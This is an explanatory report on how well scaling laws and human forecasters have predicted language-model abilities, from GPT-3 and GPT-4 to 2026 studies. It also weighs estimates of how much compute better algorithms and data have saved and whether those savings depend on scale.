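GPT-3's developers had partly expected it to get better at learning tasks from the prompt. GPT-2 had been poor at this, but loss was falling smoothly with scale, and they thought it plausible that learning from the prompt would improve smoothly too. They built GPT-3 to test this. However, they reported no forecast of which tasks it would manage, and Gwern, writing soon afterwards, knew of nobody who had made one.

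A smaller experiment with the same models suggests how such an ability develops. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave little probability to either right answer. Larger ones had learned that the question called for a president, but favoured George Washington for both. Only the largest answered both correctly. The loss on the right answers improved smoothly with model size, so tracking the loss alone would not have revealed that the mid-sized models confused the two questions.

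### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued from such cases that large models in general combine predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss hardly changes.

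"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of abilities that improved sharply as models grew. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the largest got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. When Google increased a program-writing model from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%.

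These examples are better evidence that abilities can rise steeply than that the rise was unpredictable, because nobody had made forecasts that then failed. The Gopher figures also span a nearly fiftyfold difference in model size, so performance could well have climbed gradually across that range. Later work on scoring showed that part of the steepness comes from giving credit only for fully correct answers.

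Ganguli and colleagues also argued that because people can give a language model any text, an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it, even after the developer has released the model. For example, the makers of the game *AI Dungeon* fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. Further training can bring out more abilities. Such surprises would occur even if every score rose smoothly, since a developer can only plot scores for tasks that somebody has tested.

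They thought that a larger model looks like a safe investment because developers can count on lower loss, but that no one can say in advance what harm it might do.

### GPT-4's examinations and programs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on examinations written for people and on programming tasks:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated US bar exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
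| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| AP Calculus BC, marked from 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Language, marked from 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| LeetCode programming problems, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode programming problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |

The gains were large but uneven. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the AP English Language exam, and it scored lower on AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, with 30 out of 150 compared with 36. Both models ranked below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests.

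OpenAI says it didn't train GPT-4 specifically for the examinations. A minority of the questions appeared in the training text, so OpenAI also scored each examination without them and reported the lower of the two scores. On multiple-choice questions, the base model did as well on average as the post-trained one, which suggests that most of this ability came from pretraining. The ability counts as a derived capability in the sense used here.

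We don't know how much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 came from scale, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, compute, data or training method. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 92.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, but this comparison involves more than size. OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining text and had GPT-4 write out a chain of thought.

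### What OpenAI predicted in advance

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions for HumanEval, using only information it had before the run began. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here the pass rate is the fraction of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average covers a group of problems. Krajewski and colleagues later used almost the same formula for a benchmark's overall accuracy. OpenAI's version averages the logarithms of the pass rates instead, which gives hard problems more weight. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 9.5%. OpenAI predicted this second kind of average,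 not the familiar score of 67.0%.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result was very close to the prediction. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The thousandfold extrapolation is impressive because it is far longer than those Krajewski and colleagues or Bhagia and colleagues attempted. But the method only works for problems that every model in the fit can solve at least occasionally, given enough attempts. One success in 10,000 attempts is enough, but the fit uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined if a model never succeeds. This method therefore can't predict when a missing ability will appear either.

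The same report cites hindsight neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed a downward trend, as an ability that remains hard to predict. OpenAI doesn't say it expected the reversal. Researchers had found U-shaped curves on similar tasks a few months earlier, but they couldn't predict the model size at which the curve for a given task would turn upward.

### The record of human forecasters

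Developers can run small experiments, but outside forecasters have to rely on published results and judgement. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting platform that paid prizes for accuracy. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a collection of contest problems that require a worked-out answer. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

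By the end of June 2022, the best score on MATH was 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the first year's results were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, which means the forecasters had considered so much progress very unlikely. AI experts, including Steinhardt, had also underestimated it.

Some of the error may have come from the platform. One forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, pointed out that Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, and gave a 40% chance that this explained the miss on MMLU. The same forecaster thought that the MATH result, 50.3%, would very likely have been above the 95th percentile even without that limit. Another comment suggests that forecasters who extrapolated from the published MATH results were assuming people would keep using the models in the same way. Those results came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and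 from GPT-3 given a few examples, and neither used a chain of thought or took the most common answer from several attempts.

Later forecasters came closer. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people took part in a survey by the website AI Digest on what would happen in AI during 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that they predicted a score of 88% on one benchmark by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. A respondent who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence made similar errors, somewhat overestimating benchmark scores and greatly underestimating revenue.

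This comparison doesn't establish that people have learned to forecast AI, because the two groups answered different questions and the later group was not a random sample of experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track a scenario in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities, and people who take that scenario seriously may have been more likely to respond. OpenAI also announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, so late respondents had evidence that earlier ones lacked.

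A forecast can be hard to score even when the outcome is known. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a graph of how fast METR's time horizon for coding would grow. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, actual growth had been 1.04 times as fast as its model's central trajectory, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph, which contained an error. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a new survey for 2026 on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, but those forecasts can't be scored until the year is over.

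### Predicting one ability from others

Researchers without the money to train a series of models can use models that others have released. But developers use different data and methods, so two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring ability from benchmarks instead of compute.

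"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyses the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on common benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. It uses principal component analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. Three dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in the scores, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third emphasises mainly programming.

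Within a family, each dimension S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. A weighted sum of the three dimensions then goes into an S-shaped curve that gives the score on some other task, and this curve is the same for every family. A simplified example with one dimension and invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose that the task score is 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), and that family A reaches S = 0 with a tenth of the compute that family B needs:

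| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A: S | −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Family A: score | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Family B: S | −4.4 | −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Family B: score | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The eight scores scatter when plotted against compute, with scores of both 10% and 50% at 10²² FLOP, but they lie on a single curve when plotted against S. Using many families also puts many more points on the steep part of the curve than a single family of three to five models could.

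Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to weaker models, most of which did only slightly better than guessing on the harder tasks. The curves predicted stronger models' scores much better than a fit to compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024. By September, 20 new models had come out, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves predicted their scores well.

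For arithmetic, the researchers had to make the test harder. They had planned to fit only models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), but too many of those already had nearly perfect scores. GPT-3 used about four times that compute and got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Four years of better data and methods had made this "emergent" ability possible with much less compute.

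The method also worked for agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps. Using only results from weaker models, it predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks, and GPT-4's score on another. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had a large weight in both predictions, so programming skill was a good guide to how well a model would act as an agent. The result is promising, but the test was small, with three scores from two models.

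It also differs from OpenAI's prediction because Ruan and colleagues needed GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its agent score, and nobody had those scores until the model existed. Someone planning a new model would first have to predict the benchmark scores from compute, and an unusually good training method would make that prediction inaccurate.

### How much a given amount of compute can achieve

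The models people use have gone through post-training, which makes scores vary widely even among models built on the same base. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the best score developers can expect to reach instead of the average. It gathers about 5,000 existing models and tests about 2,400 more, with release dates from 2022 to March 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that 98% of models do not exceed, because using the maximum would let a few freak results set the limit. An S-shaped curve again fitted well.

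The limits at 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute, were:

| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score | Did the limit hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% | mostly |
| BBH | difficult BIG-Bench tasks | 70% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 56% | yes |
| MATH, level 5 | the hardest MATH problems | 54% | no |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | yes |
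| GPQA | advanced science questions | 42% | yes |

To test whether the limits held, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods by date, fitted each curve to one period and checked it against the next. If a limit is still right, about 2% of the newer models should exceed it. On the four stable benchmarks, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of that figure. On MATH, too many newer models exceeded the limit. They checked the curves only at amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so the results show that limits can last, but not that they extend to much larger models.

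MATH behaved differently partly because post-training matters more there. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but well below it on MATH and IFEval. Better post-training could therefore raise MATH scores without more pretraining compute, but it could add little on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues attribute the moving limit to continuing algorithmic progress, though they did not test which methods were responsible.

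They also estimated how the limit for a model with 13 billion parameters changed between the earliest and latest models in their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this progress probably comes from much longer training. Training 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times what GPT-3 used, so large gains in a small model can be consistent with their finding that the MATH limit rose mainly at the high end of compute. The 94% figure is far above the 54% in the table because the table comes from a single fit to old and new models, which understates what recent methods can do.

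Another possible explanation is that newer models had seen the test problems. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AIME 2025, a mathematics contest from February 2025. If models released later had learned its answers, they should do better on it than their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, would suggest. Among 90 models, any such difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence that exposure didn't raise MATH scores, because those problems had been public for years before any of these models came out, and all the models could have benefited.

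Zhang and colleagues found a limit to Ruan and colleagues' method. They also reduced their benchmarks to a few dimensions, three of which explained about 95% of the variation. But across their more mixed collection of models, only the first dimension rose clearly with compute. This suggests that compute helps predict a model's overall ability, while its particular strengths depend more on how the developer trained it.

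### Abilities that no test covers

Every successful forecast described here started from a test that already existed. OpenAI needed problems that its small models could sometimes solve, and Ruan and colleagues needed a few models that did better than guessing. Their methods can predict a model's score on a given test, but they can't identify abilities that no one has thought to test.

Radford and colleagues' speculation helps somewhat with that. If models learn the tasks that people demonstrate in text, a developer can search the training data for tasks that a better predictor would have to master, and write tests for them before the model exists. The developer could then rank those tasks using Michaud and colleagues' idea of estimating how often a skill would help to predict the text. Nobody has published a list made this way and then checked it against a new model.

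Such a list would probably omit some abilities the model turned out to have and include some it lacked. Ten megabytes of stray French would have looked like too little to learn translation from, and few people would have guessed that a model able to do three-digit subtraction could not spell a word backwards. Abilities that come from further training or from a new way of using the model would be even harder to list. Forecasters had this problem with the MATH test in 2021, because they knew the test and the models of the day but not the methods that people would soon use with those models.

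## How much compute have better algorithms and data saved, and does the saving depend on scale?

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Estimates from published models range from about a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction a year. Experiments on small models show far smaller reductions, partly because some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

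### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Suppose that two methods need these (invented) amounts of compute, in FLOP:

| Loss to reach | Old method | New method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8 × 10²² | 2 × 10²² | 4 |
| 2.3 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 8 |

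A developer who spends 2 × 10²² FLOP on the new method gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 8 × 10²² FLOP. Researchers call the larger number the effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the gain. The gain doubles between the two rows, so the improvement is scale-dependent. If it were scale-independent, the gain would be 4 in both rows. Because the gain can change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, whereas most earlier work used a single number.

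Researchers express the speed of progress as a yearly factor or as the time it takes the required compute to halve. Halving every eight months equals a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. Most estimates include the effect of better data, so Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

### Estimates from published models

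The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, with their losses on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of English text called Penn Treebank. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with one change. They replaced model size N and data D with effective quantities that grow with the publication date:

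N_eff = N × e^(g_N t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D t)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if nobody trains a larger model. By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

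Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a saving of about 22,000-fold, though later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years. On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs account for somewhat less than two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold saving a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving, though this may only be because nobody trained an enormous model with 2014 methods. They also warn that the savings may depend on scale. They could not determine this from their data, because versions of their formula with exponents that changed over time fitted nearly as well as the one they chose.

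Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious objection. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, but some have better ones, and this influences how much data they use. A developer with excellent methods might stop at a modest dataset because that is enough to beat its competitors. Larger datasets would then tend to be paired with worse methods, so more data would seem to help less than it does, which would inflate the estimate of progress.

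Suppose better methods lower the removable part of the loss by 5% a year. Experiments that keep the method fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, at which a developer could get the same 5% by using 15% more data. The exponent in Ho and colleagues' fit was only about 0.04, at which the same 5% would take 3.6 times as much data. The implied logarithmic growth rate is about nine times higher, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstated progress by a factor of about nine. Applying that correction to the whole result would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years.

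That correction is too crude to adopt. Whitfill notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The bias could also make progress look slower than it was, if the developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, even a moderate correlation between dataset size and quality of methods distorted the estimates. True progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% when larger datasets went with poorer methods, and as 16.5% when they went with better ones.

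### How quickly later models catch up

A simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for models released between 2023 and 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher took capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks, and calculated a separate trend for each of twelve levels. In the median trend, compute fell 16-fold per year. It fell about 60-fold per year in an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most.

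The individual trends ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute, by outside estimates. The trend was so steep because xAI had used a great deal of compute, not because algorithms improved that much in a week. After a reader objected to the influence of such compute-heavy models, Scher left out Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

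In image recognition too, the measured rate of saving depends on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks.

Catching up with an existing model is also easier than building a better one. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and these estimates usually leave out the large model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Anson Ho cites, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation can't help anyone surpass the best existing model, so fast catch-up is weak evidence of how quickly the best models improve.

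Higher running costs also offset some of the saving in training. Scher compared two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote long chains of thought and cost more to run on the benchmarks.

In a 2025 paper on comparing benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability increases with compute within a family of models, then attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. They estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. Their estimate of the effect of compute relied on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

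Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, now guesses that the saving is about tenfold a year when post-training is included.

| Source | What it measures | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | about 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | benchmark capability | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, trends | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
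| Scher, overall view | catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | all training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are confidence intervals, others are personal judgements, and Scher's first range is the spread between capability levels. But all the central estimates are at least threefold. Anson Ho finds his own number hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold saving each year would mean a millionfold saving between two models whose designs don't look that different.

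### What individual inventions contribute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Modern component | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
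| Normalisation before each layer's main computation, instead of after | keeps the numbers in the network stable | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent | turns corrections into parameter updates | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, instead of sinusoidal | tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation, instead of GeLU | transforms signals inside a layer | 1.17 |
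| Newer learning-rate schedules | set the size of updates over time | under 1.05 |

Together these components saved less compute than the table suggests. When the researchers undid four of them at once, leaving the optimiser alone, the compute requirement rose by a factor of only 1.33, while multiplying the separate gains had predicted 3.55. When they went back to an LSTM, the most common kind of recurrent network before the Transformer, they measured a combined gain of 7.9, while multiplication predicted 21.7. Their explanation is that the parts of a network suit each other, so an old part may do worse in a modern network than it did among parts of its own time. This makes its replacement look more valuable than it was.

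This is a problem for anyone who adds up progress from published papers, because a paper typically reports the gain from one change to an otherwise good model. It also leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies for three things they could not test well: better datasets (about 3-fold), better tokenizers (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network (2-fold). Including these raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

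### How a better design can save more at larger scale

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the results were

loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067) for LSTMs

loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093) for Transformers

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on compute. At a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a loss of 4.4, each network must cut its removable loss from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. That requires about 98 times as much compute for an LSTM (1.36^(1/0.067)) and about 27 times as much for a Transformer (1.36^(1/0.093)). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6, from 7.9 to roughly 28. Gundlach and colleagues report 29. If both power laws continued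 to hold, each further halving of the removable loss would multiply the advantage by about 18.

The changes made to Transformers since 2017 saved about the same share of compute at every size tested, since the old-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's. The choice of optimiser also made little difference to the exponent. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had also found that other improved designs changed the exponent little.

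Dividing compute better between model size and data can also save more at larger scale, without any change in the network. OpenAI's 2020 advice led to models that were too large, increasingly so at bigger budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to DeepMind's 2022 advice. The table gives the gain with DeepMind's published constants, which they used, and with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected ones:

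| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, published constants | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 18 |
| Gain, corrected constants | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The correction roughly halves the gain at the largest budgets. Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time, which is closer to the second row. Both rows assume that developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 advice exactly, but for many models only the developer knows how it made that choice.

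### Extrapolating to large models

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they give as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7-fold from dividing compute better, and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts designs. Together these make about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is only about 6.5 times as large. Better data, or inventions that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, might explain the difference.

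The figure of 3,360 comes from the latest version of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and an even earlier version implied more than 20,000 by 2025.

Such changes are unsurprising because the estimate for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments, which used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

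The LSTM curve may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. But they trained the models on passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages, so the experiments could also have understated that advantage. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large it was in 2023.

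### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

If a gain grows with scale, it can look like steady invention when nobody is inventing anything. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, asks readers to imagine that developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only build larger Transformers. An invented example shows what a researcher would measure if the Transformer's advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in compute:

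| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over an LSTM | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Gain over the first Transformer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Algorithms seem to double in efficiency with each generation when compared with LSTMs, but they don't improve at all when compared with the first Transformer. Both rows are correct, though only the second shows what a developer who already uses Transformers has gained. Gundlach and colleagues found the same contrast with their own curves. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, the measured gain grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and didn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

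Ho and colleagues' method is open to this error because their main formula assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale. Greater savings that come from using larger models then look like progress over time.

Byrnes therefore thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected division of compute, better learning algorithms have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes, an outsider with no experience of training language models, checks this estimate against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), more efficient use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better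 data (8-fold). These are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that modest algorithmic gains are compatible with a large fall in cost.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 700-fold fall, between 2019 and 2026, in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss, but attributes it to algorithmic progress. The nanochat result is a reason for caution about that explanation, since hardware, data and engineering can each account for a large share of such savings.

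### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effects of data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe (the network's design, optimiser and training settings) and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The first dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of text similar to GPT-2's training data. The last was UltraFineWeb, which its makers had filtered from a much larger crawl using a program trained to recognise useful text.

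Because the training text varied, they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of losses. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. A fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores.

If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, which means the compute needed halved about every 13 months. All of the recipes were for Transformers, so the comparison starts after the largest architectural gain that Gundlach and colleagues found and doesn't contradict their result. The 3.7-fold gain from six years of model research is also consistent with Byrnes's estimate of less than tenfold.

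The gain from data may be smaller in large models. Patel and Han argue that a small model benefits from careful selection because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can learn what is useful from mixed material. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger, poorer collection. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a study which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until no filtering works best. Gundlach and colleagues cite another study, which compared datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the creators of the newest one claimed a tenfold gain.

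The ratio between the gains from data and the gains from design could also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Most of the ten are multiple-choice, and a program that selects informative pages may favour text that helps with such questions.

A compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP also leaves out some of what model research achieved. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was to make much larger training runs workable, which a small experiment can't measure.

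### Would progress slow if compute stopped growing?

If many savings appeared only because training runs grew, savings should be smaller when runs stop growing. Forethought estimates the difference using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold. Had every developer stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and the compute needed for a given level of performance would have halved every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers, so progress without it would be much slower.

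Forethought also suspects that Gundlach and colleagues underestimated scale-dependence because they counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. One other study put the gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and another put it at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. The gain from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but Forethought found no conclusive evidence of this.

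A lack of compute could also prevent researchers from recognising a good idea, because an improvement that depends on scale may look unremarkable in small experiments. Some methods also help small models but not large ones, and researchers would have trouble identifying these without running large experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible limit with a deliberately extreme formula:

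capability = min(A, T) × T

A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute, in arbitrary units. With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further improvement in A does not raise capability until T grows.

But they also give a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Compute was growing, so researchers had a strong incentive to look for methods that work well at large scale and little reason to look for the best use of a fixed amount of compute. If growth stopped, they could shift to the second goal, as academic groups with few chips already have. The results of Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, because they describe what researchers found while compute was growing.

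Patel and Han's experiment provides some evidence that progress at fixed compute is possible. Their 44-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP came entirely from better recipes and data, not from the switch to Transformers. Most of it came from data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Anson Ho points out that models improved in the year before his essay even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But the people who developed the recipes and datasets in Patel and Han's experiment could learn from other developers' larger runs, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have found without those runs.

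Forethought offers another argument against a slowdown. If each level of compute makes new kinds of improvement worthwhile, many might still be undiscovered when compute stopped growing at a very high level. Algorithms could then advance quickly for a while without more compute, perhaps faster than they did at lower levels. This is possible, but nobody can estimate how many of these improvements exist.

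A freeze would probably slow progress in pretraining algorithms. It might slow overall progress less, because improvements in data and post-training may depend less on larger runs.

### What this means for forecasts

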